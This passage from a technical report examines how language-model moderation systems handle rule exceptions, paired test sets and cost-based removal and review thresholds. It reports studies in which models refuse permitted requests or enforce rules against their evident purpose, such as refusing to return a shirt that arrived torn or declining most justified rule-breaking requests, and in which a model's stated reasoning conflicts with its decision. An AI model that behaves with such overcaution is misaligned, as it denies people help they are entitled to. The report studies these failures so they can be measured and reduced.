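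With the policy in its prompt, Qwen3.5's average recall over the four levels fell from about 50 to 46 percent. Recall fell from 77 to 66 percent for a version trained on labeled posts, and from 84 to 83 percent for the system that Lu and colleagues built at Xiaohongshu. That system finds up to 16 similar past cases and uses their current labels as votes, so staff change the policy by relabeling old cases.

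The comparison gives the company's system an advantage, because it received new expert labels for the past cases that the exemptions affected, while the prompted model received only a description of the rules. Even so, the study suggests that showing a system decided cases is a practical option when an exception is hard to put into words. Examples can also cause errors. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced Bluesky's detailed rules with the ten labeled posts per category most similar to the one under review, the models flagged far more permitted posts, often as "rude", than they did with typical examples of each label.

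These results cover models up to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all weaker than the strongest models available in December 2026. The Xiaohongshu study used GPT-6.1 Sol only to summarize posts before another program judged them. The newest models will probably score higher, but a buyer would need to test one to find out by how much.

### Whether a policy's text can carry the context

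Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that even a more accurate model might lack knowledge about a community that no prompt contains. Besides applying the rules, moderators discuss hard cases with each other, hear appeals and notice when the meaning of a word has shifted. A volunteer who runs a forum may know, for example, that two members have traded the same insult for years. Once a model applies the rules, the volunteers stop handling those cases and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to revise the rules.

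Neumann and colleagues add that the operator's policy is only one of the instructions a model receives. The company that built the model also gives it instructions, which take priority, so an exception permitting some insults might conflict with a general instruction to avoid abuse. They also argue that a model can't take responsibility for a decision, and conclude that models should only assist people. They did not run an experiment of their own.

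One reply is that human moderators often lack the context too. A contractor who has a few seconds for each post doesn't know the poster, their friends or the history of their jokes. Even community members disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the labels for the slur audit, found that its annotators applied no single consistent rule to reclaimed language. Whether the poster belonged to the group mattered more for some slurs than for others. It would be unfair to call a model's answer an error whenever it differed from a majority of three out of five annotators.

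This reply is strong against anyone who compares a model with an ideal moderator. For a large platform, the relevant comparison is with the reviewers it employs, working with the same information and time limit. The reply is much weaker for a small forum, where the volunteers know the members.

It also doesn't affect the point about responsibility. The operator can supply some of the missing context by adding information to the prompt, such as the earlier messages in a conversation or the name of the group where someone posted. But a more detailed prompt can't give anyone the right to have somebody reconsider a decision.

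### How to build a paired test set

An operator can learn more about how a model handles exceptions from a few hundred well-chosen pairs of items than from thousands of ordinary posts. The items in each pair are as similar as possible, except that an exception applies to only one of them. If both contain the same slur, for example, a model that classifies by the slur alone will give both the same answer and get one wrong.

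Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had models judge the same text under different rules. One rule prohibited harmful intent and another prohibited usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks only the rule on intent, but Llama 3.1 flagged it under both. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 got both answers right in 99 percent of cases where the two rules called for the same answer, but in only 29 percent of cases where they called for different answers. These figures are rough because the labels used as correct answers came from another model's ratings, although a majority of five human reviewers agreed with 84 percent of the labels for intent and 98 percent of those for instructions.

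The bus post can supply three kinds of pair:

- Change the words. The permitted version ends, "Nobody should have to hear that word." The prohibited version ends, "About time somebody said it."
- Change the context. The reply "This old ___ is fine, thanks for asking" comes from the neighbor herself in one version and from the man on the bus, mocking her, in the other.
- Change the policy. The post stays the same, but one version of the policy permits quoting a slur to condemn it and the other prohibits slurs without exception.

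The same approach works for the film review. In one transcript, the clip is followed by a minute of analysis, and in the other by a minute of the critic asking viewers to subscribe. The policy would have to state what counts as criticism, since no court has ruled on whether an invented video is fair use.

Real posts with minimal edits work best, because invented posts tend to be too clear. Pairs of unedited comments are also an option. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) uses PluRule, a collection that matches a rule-breaking Reddit comment with a permitted one from the same discussion. Such comments are more natural, but the two in a pair differ in many ways, so a wrong answer is harder to trace to the exception.

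The set also needs variety, because if every permitted post contains the phrase "nobody should", a model can pass by detecting that phrase. Some posts should condemn a slur through sarcasm, and some should only pretend to condemn it, as in "I would never call her that, even if everyone knows it's true." Items that independent labelers disagree on belong in a separate group, where the tester can check whether the system refers them to a person.

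#### Scoring the pairs

The tester should report accuracy on permitted items and prohibited items separately, and also the share of pairs in which the model got both right. In this invented example, three systems judge 200 pairs:

| Result | System A | System B | Removes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Both removed | 70 | 6 | 200 |
| Both left up | 6 | 70 | 0 |
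| Both items wrong | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy on permitted items | 63% | 95% | 0% |
| Accuracy on prohibited items | 95% | 63% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all items | 79% | 79% | 50% |

Systems A and B have the same overall accuracy, but A removes more than a third of the posts that the exception protects, and B leaves up more than a third of the abusive posts. Each system classifies both posts correctly in 60 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

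This scoring also helps with a problem like ShieldGemma's. Suppose the operator of System A adds a sentence about the exception and accuracy on permitted items rises. More pairs will have both items right if the model is applying the exception more accurately, but if it is only flagging less, pairs will mostly move from "both removed" to "both left up". Mazzoni and Failla found a similar effect in Laya, a model that returns a choice or a probability instead of writing text. Showing it past cases often changed how much it flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

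Each exception needs its own pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the share that a system gets right is at most about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to find a serious failure. At 100 pairs each, ten exceptions would take 2,000 items. Running the full policy on all 4,000 ModerationBench posts cost about $41 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $63 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so one run on 2,000 similar items might cost $20 to $30, far less than the human labeling would cost.

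Precision depends on the share of posts that break the rule, which is fixed at half in a paired set, so the operator still needs a random sample of real posts to measure it. The operator should keep the paired set private, leave its items out of the prompt's examples, and rerun the test whenever the policy, the prompt or the model changes.

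## Testing whether language models weigh a rule's purpose

A policy's writer cannot foresee every case that deserves an exception. Suppose a platform's rule reads only "Do not post slurs". The bus post breaks this rule as written, but a reader who assumes that the platform wants to protect people from abuse may conclude that the post should stay up, because the person who posted it is objecting to abuse. To find an unwritten exception, a model has to work out what the rule is for. Otherwise it will enforce the rule in every case the policy's writer forgot to exempt, but it will invent exceptions that nobody approved if it infers purposes too freely.

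### The guide dog

Researchers who study how people interpret rules use a design that separates a rule's text from its purpose. In one example, participants read that a restaurant owner posts the rule "No Dogs Permitted" to prevent interruptions by unruly pets, and that four people then come in.

| Case | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Joe brings his unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
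| Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Bill brings a badly behaved monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve has a dinner meeting with colleagues | No | No |

Participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that each person broke the rule. If only the wording mattered, Derek would score the same as Joe, and Bill the same as Steve. If only the purpose mattered, Derek would score the same as Steve. The same design works for moderation. Under a bare rule against slurs, the bus post corresponds to the guide dog, and a post that calls the neighbor vermin without using a slur corresponds to the monkey.

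*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments of this kind on 13 models. The first compared 115 people with four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on rules about dogs, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The original stories were online, so a model might have memorized how people answered them. The researchers therefore used new stories, written after the models' training data ended, for some of the people and some of the model runs.

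A rule's text and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, on old and new stories. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points on the old stories and 2.8 on the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by between 3.1 and 4.2 points on the old stories and between 2.6 and 3.5 on the new ones. The researchers had expected no difference between the two sets. Memorized answers can't explain why the models shifted in the same direction as people.

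A second experiment used newer and cheaper models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the instructions and the order of the rating scale. The models' average ratings still followed people's closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

#### Turning the guide dog away

A model can take account of a rule's purpose and still enforce the rule in a case that breaks only its text. In a third experiment, which asked for yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89 to 98 percent of such cases, depending on whether it was prompted to hurry or to reflect. For Gemini Pro, the range was 54 to 70 percent. People also gave the text more weight than the purpose, especially when they had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

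The question itself may explain some of this. A person can agree that Derek broke the rule and also think the restaurant should seat him. An enforcement system has to decide whether to act, so its prompt should ask that as well as whether the item breaks the rule.

The models' answers varied less than people's did, even though Nunes and colleagues had set each model's randomness to match the human spread as closely as possible. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation of the ratings for a single case was 1.16 points among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. Consistency is useful to a platform, since two users who post the same thing should get the same result. But if people split 60 to 40 on a case, a model might give the majority's answer nearly every time, so running one model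 repeatedly is a poor way to find the cases that people would dispute.

Two of the experiments tested the effect of telling models to hurry. People rely more on purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, but the instruction should make no difference to a model, because it doesn't change how much computing the model does before giving a one-number answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave text and purpose the same weight whether or not they were told to hurry. All four newer models changed their judgments at least slightly, two of them in the same direction as people. A prompt change that looks harmless can therefore alter a model's decisions.

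More reasoning didn't help much. In the last experiment, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged cases at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Most gave the same pattern of answers at every level, though Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the rule's text at high effort. In a small sample of the models' written reasoning, few passages mentioned the rule's purpose.

### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

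In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger was badly injured in a car accident, and the court had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to her damages. Kansas capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering at $250,000, while under Nebraska law she would receive the full $750,000.

The correct answer depended on where she sued. Wyoming had a fixed rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota used a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both the passenger and the driver lived. They also varied whether the passenger or the driver seemed more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

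GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions of the case. The judges reached it 52 percent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree.

The experiment is strong evidence that GPT-5 can follow a stated law through a long set of legal documents, and that personal details don't easily distract it. Both abilities matter in enforcement, where a likable uploader shouldn't get more leeway than an unpleasant one. But the experiment contained no case in which the right answer was to make an exception, and it counted every departure from the designers' answer as an error. A model that never makes exceptions, even for a guide dog under a no-dogs rule, could therefore score 100 percent.

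The judges' departures from the law were partly systematic. They applied the Kansas limit in 31 percent of cases, although under the designers' reading of the law it should have applied in 46 percent. The gap was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which left more room for discretion. A plausible explanation is that some judges thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds.

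Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If that was a reasonable reading, the 52 percent understates how often the judges followed the law. Anyone who tests a model on fair use will face the same problem, since fair use is also a standard. A researcher who fixes one answer for each case may be measuring how often the model agrees with the researcher.

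Posner and Saran worry more about formalism, or applying rules as written regardless of the consequences. Judges who depart from a rule to avoid an injustice may help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance. If so, a perfectly formalistic model could endanger the rule of law. They leave open whether models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

The newest models tested were the most formalistic. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, compared with 92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent, but it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, so it was not guessing. It may have preferred the law of the parties' home state regardless of the instructions.

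### A shirt that arrived torn

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tested exceptions more directly in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They gave 303 people and 13 models ten everyday scenarios, each with a policy and a request that violated it to one of six degrees. In one, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 percent of people bought it, while the models almost always refused. In another, 59.6 percent of people approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 9.4 percent approved one 15 miles outside. The models mostly refused whatever the distance.

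Strictness about a number isn't always a mistake, since a limit on the length of a clip is only predictable if it is firm.

The models' answers in another scenario are harder to defend. A shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer asks to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Of the people asked, 72.7 percent would process the return, but the models refused in the vast majority of cases. The company presumably wants to avoid paying for damage that customers cause, so this customer is in much the same position as Derek with his guide dog. OpenAI's o1 explained that the shirt was not in its original condition, which is true but ignores the rule's likely purpose.

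DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking models to apply an ethical theory did little. When GPT-4o was told to weigh the consequences of buying the flour, its answer was that spending the extra cent might upset the friend. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Training the models on people's answers worked much better.

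| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

GPT-4o made this gain with only 50 explanations per scenario, though the researchers trained it on just some of the scenarios. Models trained with explanations for one scenario also moved closer to people on the others, and the remaining gaps averaged 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. A platform that wants to train its own model therefore has good reason to save its moderators' explanations as well as their verdicts, even though Gemini did slightly better with verdicts alone.

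The people in this study were not professionals, and trained moderators might follow a written policy more closely. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict compliance may be better where an exception could have serious legal consequences.

### Recognizing an exception without acting on it

A model may notice a good reason for an exception and still not act on it. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote prompts that generated 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, unfairly applied or imposed by someone without the authority to do so. Others were valid, but the user had a compelling reason to break them. A control group of requests involved valid rules and gave no compelling reason to break them.

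Eighteen versions of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 together declined 75.4 percent of the requests in which there was a good reason to break the rule. They discussed that reason in more than half of these refusals. They helped least often with requests that relied on a justified exception to a valid rule, doing so 22.7 percent of the time.

These figures measure how willing models are to help users evade rules, not how they would enforce them. The requests deliberately asked how to get around a rule rather than how to challenge it, and an assistant may reasonably prefer to help with an appeal. A model that won't help Derek sneak his dog past a doorman might still let the dog in if it were enforcing the rule itself. Another model graded the responses, and human reviewers found that it tended to give too much credit for discussing the reason.

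A model that helps more often doesn't necessarily have better judgment. Grok 4 helped most often, with 58.0 percent of the justified requests, but it also helped with 33.5 percent of the requests in the control group.

The most useful finding for enforcement is that a model's explanation can conflict with its decision. An operator can check for this by having a program flag every removal where the explanation describes the writer as quoting a slur to condemn it. This would catch cases where the model interpreted the post correctly and removed it anyway, but not cases where it misread the post.

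### One rule or fifty-seven

So far, each model has had one rule to apply, but a real policy may have dozens. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that models judge a rule differently when they are given the other rules too. They had six models check 500 conversations between users and chatbots against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its own models, first one rule at a time and then all together.

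When models saw all 57 rules instead of only one, the share of conversations they judged to be violations changed by a statistically significant amount for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model. Nearly all of these changes were decreases. For example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules.

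Liao and colleagues also compared each model's overall verdict on a conversation with the verdict implied by its separate checks, in which one broken rule was enough for a violation. The two verdicts differed in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations when the models were given two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent when they were given all 57.

The study had no answer key, so it can't show which verdicts were right. The surrounding rules may weaken a rule that should be absolute, or they may supply context that makes the milder verdict correct. Separate checks also risk over-enforcement. If a model wrongly finds a violation in 2 percent of separate checks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 57 checks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or about 68 percent.

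A platform that checks rules one at a time has to include the relevant exceptions in each check. The researchers allowed for this by adding any other rules that the tested rule explicitly mentioned. If a platform keeps "Do not post slurs" on one page and the exception for posts that condemn slurs on another, with no reference between the two, it could lose the exception when it splits up the policy.

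Better instructions do not reliably solve the problem. When the prompt required a verdict on every rule before the overall one, inconsistency fell for three models and rose for two. An operator can run the paired posts described earlier with and without this requirement and keep the version that gets more pairs right.

### Tests on parody, quotation and fair use

There is much less evidence on copyright exceptions. Most copyright benchmarks for language models test whether a model reproduces protected text or refuses to, not whether it can judge someone else's upload. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that no single benchmark fully captures defenses such as fair use.

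*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, which is designed around EU law and is the most detailed attempt to score exceptions. A language model rates how similar two texts are in aspects such as style, characters and plot. It also rates how well the second text fits the exceptions for parody, pastiche and quotation. The parody scale has five levels, from 0 ("no parody") to 10 ("strong parody").

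Scharrenberg and Sun trained small Llama models on translated Dutch literature and used PSALM to test whether the training made the models' writing more like the originals. It did, but that result doesn't show whether a parody score of 8 would agree with a court's ruling. They chose the scoring weights by judgment and say that legal experts still need to validate the scores. They also left out anything that a judge could not assess from the texts alone, so PSALM can't take account of a license or lost sales.

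Work on US fair use is at an earlier stage. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system, developed partly in response to wrongful takedowns, that looks up legal material to help answer fair use questions. In *Fair Use Evaluation Tool*, Chang, Wei and Wylonis use GPT-4o to score a video's frames and transcript on the four fair use factors, but they give no accuracy figures.

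Decided court cases have known outcomes to grade a model's answers against, but Posner and Saran give two reasons for caution about using them. The first is that the court's opinion may have been in the model's training data. *Campbell*, the case about the parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", is so famous that a correct answer would be very weak evidence that a model had weighed the rule's purpose. The second is that cases with published opinions are an unrepresentative sample, because most disputes end without one.

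A better test would use recent uploads that several copyright lawyers had judged independently, and would report results separately for the uploads they disagreed on. Even a few hundred such uploads would greatly improve on the present evidence.

### Purposes and facts that a system has to find

The guide dog experiments suggest that models weigh a rule's purpose much as people do, while the torn shirt experiment suggests that they follow its wording. Much of the difference may come from what the prompts contain. The guide dog prompt states why the restaurant's rule exists, that Derek is blind and that his dog is well trained. The shirt prompt states the facts but leaves the model to infer the rule's purpose. A moderation system often has to work out both the facts and the purpose, because it receives only the rule and the post.

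This explanation is plausible but unproven. The two studies also used different models and different questions, one about whether somebody broke a rule and the other about what to do. Neither study compared the same cases with and without a stated purpose.

An operator can make that comparison with three versions of each test item. For the bus post, they would be:

1. The prompt gives the rule and its purpose, and describes the post as one that quotes a slur to condemn it.
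2. The prompt gives the rule and its purpose, followed by the post itself.
3. The prompt gives only the rule and the post.

If errors rise sharply between the first version and the second, the model has trouble finding the relevant facts in the post. A rise between the second and the third means it has trouble inferring the rule's purpose, and adding a sentence about the purpose to the policy may be an easy improvement.

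In the second version, the film review is harder than the bus post because the model has to find the 20-second clip in a ten-minute transcript and notice that the reviewer spends the next minute analyzing it.

Stating a rule's purpose can also increase over-enforcement. A model that excuses Derek because of the purpose may also use it to turn away Bill's monkey, which the written rule allows. In the yes-or-no experiment, Gemini Pro found a violation in nearly half of the cases that violated the rule's purpose but not its text, and Claude 3 Opus in about a fifth. An operator who wants the model to use the purpose only to excuse users should say so in the prompt and include cases like Bill's in the test set.

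## Setting thresholds and choosing when a person decides

A model that does well on such tests will still give uncertain results for many items. The operator has to decide whether the system removes each of these items, leaves it up or sends it to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the item is to break the rule and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The removal threshold

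Let *p* be the probability that an item breaks the rule, read with its exceptions. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful removal and *L* the cost of leaving a violation up. Removal does harm only if the rule permits the item, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Leaving the item up does harm only if it breaks the rule, so the expected cost is *pL*. Removal is better when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pL*, which rearranges to

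*p* > *W*/(*W* + *L*).

The threshold depends only on how bad each error is relative to the other. It is 0.2 if leaving a violation up is four times as bad as a wrongful removal (*W* = 1, *L* = 4), and 0.8 if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as leaving a violation up. By the same formula, an operator who removes only items that score above 0.95 is treating a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation, whether or not anyone intended that.

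Meta raised its thresholds in early 2025. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". He called this a trade-off because the filters would catch less bad material. Engadget later reported a rise in violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook, but Meta had loosened its rules at the same time, so the higher thresholds may explain only part of the rise.

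Whoever chooses *W* and *L* has to decide whose losses to count. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of a moderation error from the business a company loses when customers leave. This estimate omits most of the harm to the woman whose bus post is removed.

How much worse a miss is than a false flag also affects which model to choose. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested older, mostly small models on about 1,400 items. OLMo 2 flagged 10 percent of the harmless items and missed 54 percent of the harmful ones, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19 percent and missed 9 percent. If 5 percent of items are harmful and each error counts as 1, OLMo's errors average 0.12 per item and Qwen's 0.18. If a miss counts as 10 instead, Qwen becomes the better choice, averaging 0.22 to OLMo's 0.36.

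### The review band

Suppose a person can review the item at a cost of *c* and always decides correctly. Review is better than leaving the item up when *c* < *pL*, that is, when *p* > *c*/*L*. It is better than removal when *c* < (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *c*/*W*. Review is therefore the best option when *p* is between *c*/*L* and 1 − *c*/*W*.

With *W* = 1, *L* = 4 and *c* = 0.2, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.8.

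| *p* | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.20 | Leave up |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Remove |

The band contains the old threshold of 0.2, which now applies only when no reviewer is available. As review gets more expensive, the band narrows toward that threshold and disappears when *c* reaches *WL*/(*W* + *L*), or 0.8 in this example.

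#### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers make both kinds of error. If they remove a share *a* of permitted items and leave up a share *m* of violations, a review costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*aW* + *pmL*. Comparing this with the other two choices gives a band from

(*c* + *aW*)/(*aW* + (1 − *m*)*L*) to ((1 − *a*)*W* − *c*)/((1 − *a*)*W* + *mL*).

If both of the reviewer's error rates are 10 percent, the band in the example shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.54. At 20 percent, it runs from 0.12 to 0.38. The upper end falls faster because a reviewer looking at a likely violation can only make things worse by leaving it up, and that mistake counts four times as much as a wrongful removal.

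Reviewers may also be much worse at judging exceptions than ordinary posts. If they wrongly remove half of the posts that quote a slur to condemn it, and still miss 10 percent of violations, the band for such posts is only 0.17 to 0.33. Training reviewers on the exception would then help more than sending them more posts.

#### A full queue

When the band contains more items than reviewers can handle, they should start with those where a review prevents the largest expected loss. This is the expected loss from the automated decision, the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*W*. In the example, it is largest at the threshold of 0.2, where it is 0.8. At *p* = 0.5, where the system is most uncertain, it is only 0.5. Prioritizing items this way has the same effect as raising *c* until reviewers can handle every item in the band. With *c* raised to 0.5, the band runs from 0.125 to 0.5.

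Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compared several ways of choosing which of 142,658 online comments to review, counting a missed violation as five times as bad as a wrongful removal. After correcting the model's scores, Yadav found that choosing the comments with scores closest to the removal threshold worked much better than choosing at random. Choosing those with scores closest to 0.5 worked slightly worse than random.

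A queue also causes delay, and the item must be either visible or hidden in the meantime. Suppose half of the harm from a mistake happens before anyone reviews the item. Leaving it visible then adds an expected harm of 0.5*pL*, and hiding it adds 0.5(1 − *p*)*W*. The band shrinks from 0.05–0.8 to 0.1–0.6, and the operator should hide waiting items only if *p* is above 0.2, the original removal threshold.

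In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated how much exposure to hate speech a limited staff could prevent on Twitter. They had people label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, then simulated a review queue ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. The number of moderators Twitter had reported could prevent only 24.5 percent of exposure, averaged over six languages. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. Preventing 80 percent of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue, so how much of the queue people reviewed was largely a budget decision.

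### Where the probability comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks whether a post breaks the policy, a program can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to add up to 1. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, *p* is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Some providers hide these probabilities, but the program can ask the model to state its confidence as part of its answer.

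The thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of items scored 0.9 break the rule. Scores often aren't calibrated. Yadav audited an inexpensive commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49 percent of human raters had called the comment toxic. With the costs in the example, a system that relied on the 0.97 score would remove the comment at an expected cost of 0.51, while a review would cost 0.2.

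A common way to measure calibration error is to group items by score and average the gap between each group's score and its actual result, so a perfectly calibrated system has an error of 0. In Yadav's test of 14 newer models, the error ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but these figures are rough because the test used only 56 comments. The six general models in Hu's study had errors between 0.13 and 0.37, and all were overconfident. The confidence they stated when asked for a number from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but the token probabilities were better at ranking which answers were likely to be wrong.

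Asking a model to reason first can make its scores less useful. The reasoning has usually stated the conclusion before the model writes "yes" or "no", so the probability of that final word is close to 0 or 1 even if the case was difficult. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this at Meta, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. One of the two remedies they tried was to run the model several times and average the probabilities, so that a post gets a middling score when the runs disagree. Most of the benefit came from the first four runs.

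Their other remedy was to have the model give a first answer, answer narrower questions about the evidence, and then decide again. On one task, when 90 percent of its flags had to be correct, this raised the share of violations the system could find from 5 to 59 percent.

#### Correcting the scores

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose an operator calibrates a model on a test set in which half the items are violations, like the paired sets described earlier. A score of 0.8 then means four violations for every permitted item. If only 2.7 percent of ordinary posts are unsafe, as Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, the operator has to multiply those odds by 0.027/0.973, which gives a true probability of about 0.1. An item that seemed just short of the threshold for automatic removal is then near the bottom of the review band. The operator should calibrate on a random sample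 of real traffic or adjust for the difference in base rates.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to fit the labeled data. With a constant of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.27. The constants for Hu's six models were between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

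Hu notes that this correction never changes a model's predicted label, which is true when the cutoff is 0.5, because the correction pulls every score toward 0.5 without crossing it. But if the removal threshold is 0.2, the item that moved from 0.05 to 0.27 is now above it. The operator has to correct the scores before applying the cost formula.

#### Calibration on exceptions

A system can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the posts that an exception might cover. Suppose it gives 5,000 posts a score of about 0.9, and 4,500 of them break the rule, which matches the score. Of the 5,000, 200 contain a slur and some sign of quotation, and only 120 of those break the rule. The probability of a violation in this group is therefore 0.6, so a reviewer should decide on these posts rather than the system removing them automatically.

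To find this, the operator has to select posts by something the system can detect in advance, such as quotation marks or a phrase like "he called her". If the operator selected only posts that an exception protects, even a perfectly calibrated system would look overconfident. It might have given some of those posts a score of 0.6 because similar posts often break the rule, but the selection leaves out the ones that do.

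The same caution applies to Hu's results. Llama 3.1 had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, which means it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. But any imperfect system would show some gap between the two groups.

With 200 posts in the group, the margin of error around a share of 60 percent is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to show that 0.9 is wrong. The operator can then fit a separate correction for these posts or send all of them to a person.

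### Actions milder than removal

An operator who is unsure about an item can do something less drastic than remove it. A milder action does less harm to a permitted item, so a lower probability can justify it. But it usually also prevents less of the harm from a violation. If it costs a permitted uploader *w* and prevents a share *e* of the harm *L*, it is better than doing nothing when

*p* > *w*/(*w* + *eL*).

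Suppose that a warning label does a permitted uploader one-tenth as much harm as removal and prevents 40 percent of the harm from a violation. With *L* = 4, its threshold is about 0.06, compared with 0.2 for removal. Halving an item's audience might do a permitted uploader half as much harm as removal and prevent half the harm from a violation, in which case its threshold would still be 0.2. A milder action is useful at lower probabilities than removal only if it reduces the harm to permitted uploaders by a larger proportion than it reduces the harm prevented.

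| Action | Cost to a permitted uploader | When it works poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Some viewers distrust or skip the item | Seeing the item is harmful even with a warning |
| Reduced reach | A smaller audience, often without the uploader's knowledge | The target of an insult is among the people who still see it |
| Delay before publication | Almost nothing for a recipe, almost everything for live news | The harm is the same whenever the item appears |
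| Redirected revenue | Lost income, which the platform can repay if it holds the money | The harm isn't financial |
| Question to the uploader | A few seconds and some annoyance | The uploader has a reason to lie |

Tonneau and colleagues recommend reducing the reach of posts to limit exposure to hate while preserving expression. They found no evidence that Twitter's version had worked, since violent hate got about as much early engagement as comparable tweets. Reduced reach is also hard to challenge if the uploader can't tell it has happened.

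Whether a mild action is worth using depends on the cost of a review. When a review costs *c* = 0.2, the label in the example is never the best choice, because its expected cost is more than 0.23 wherever it beats leaving the item up. If a full queue raises the effective cost of a review to 0.5, the label is best between 0.06 and 0.17, review between 0.17 and 0.5, and removal above 0.5.

#### Small wrongs in large numbers

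A lower threshold also affects many more permitted items. Suppose that removing everything above 0.2 would wrongly remove 10,000 posts, while labeling everything above 0.06 might wrongly label 150,000. If a wrongful removal does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful label does 0.1, labeling does less harm to each affected uploader but more in total, at 15,000 units compared with 10,000.

The lower threshold could still be right if it prevents enough harm. But this arithmetic is right only if small losses simply add up, and they may not. Someone who often writes about racism could get a label on every post and lose most of her readers. Uploaders are also less likely to dispute a small loss, so the operator receives fewer complaints per mistake. An operator should therefore track how often mild actions affect the same person, and count the mistaken ones in its error rate.

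#### Asking the uploader

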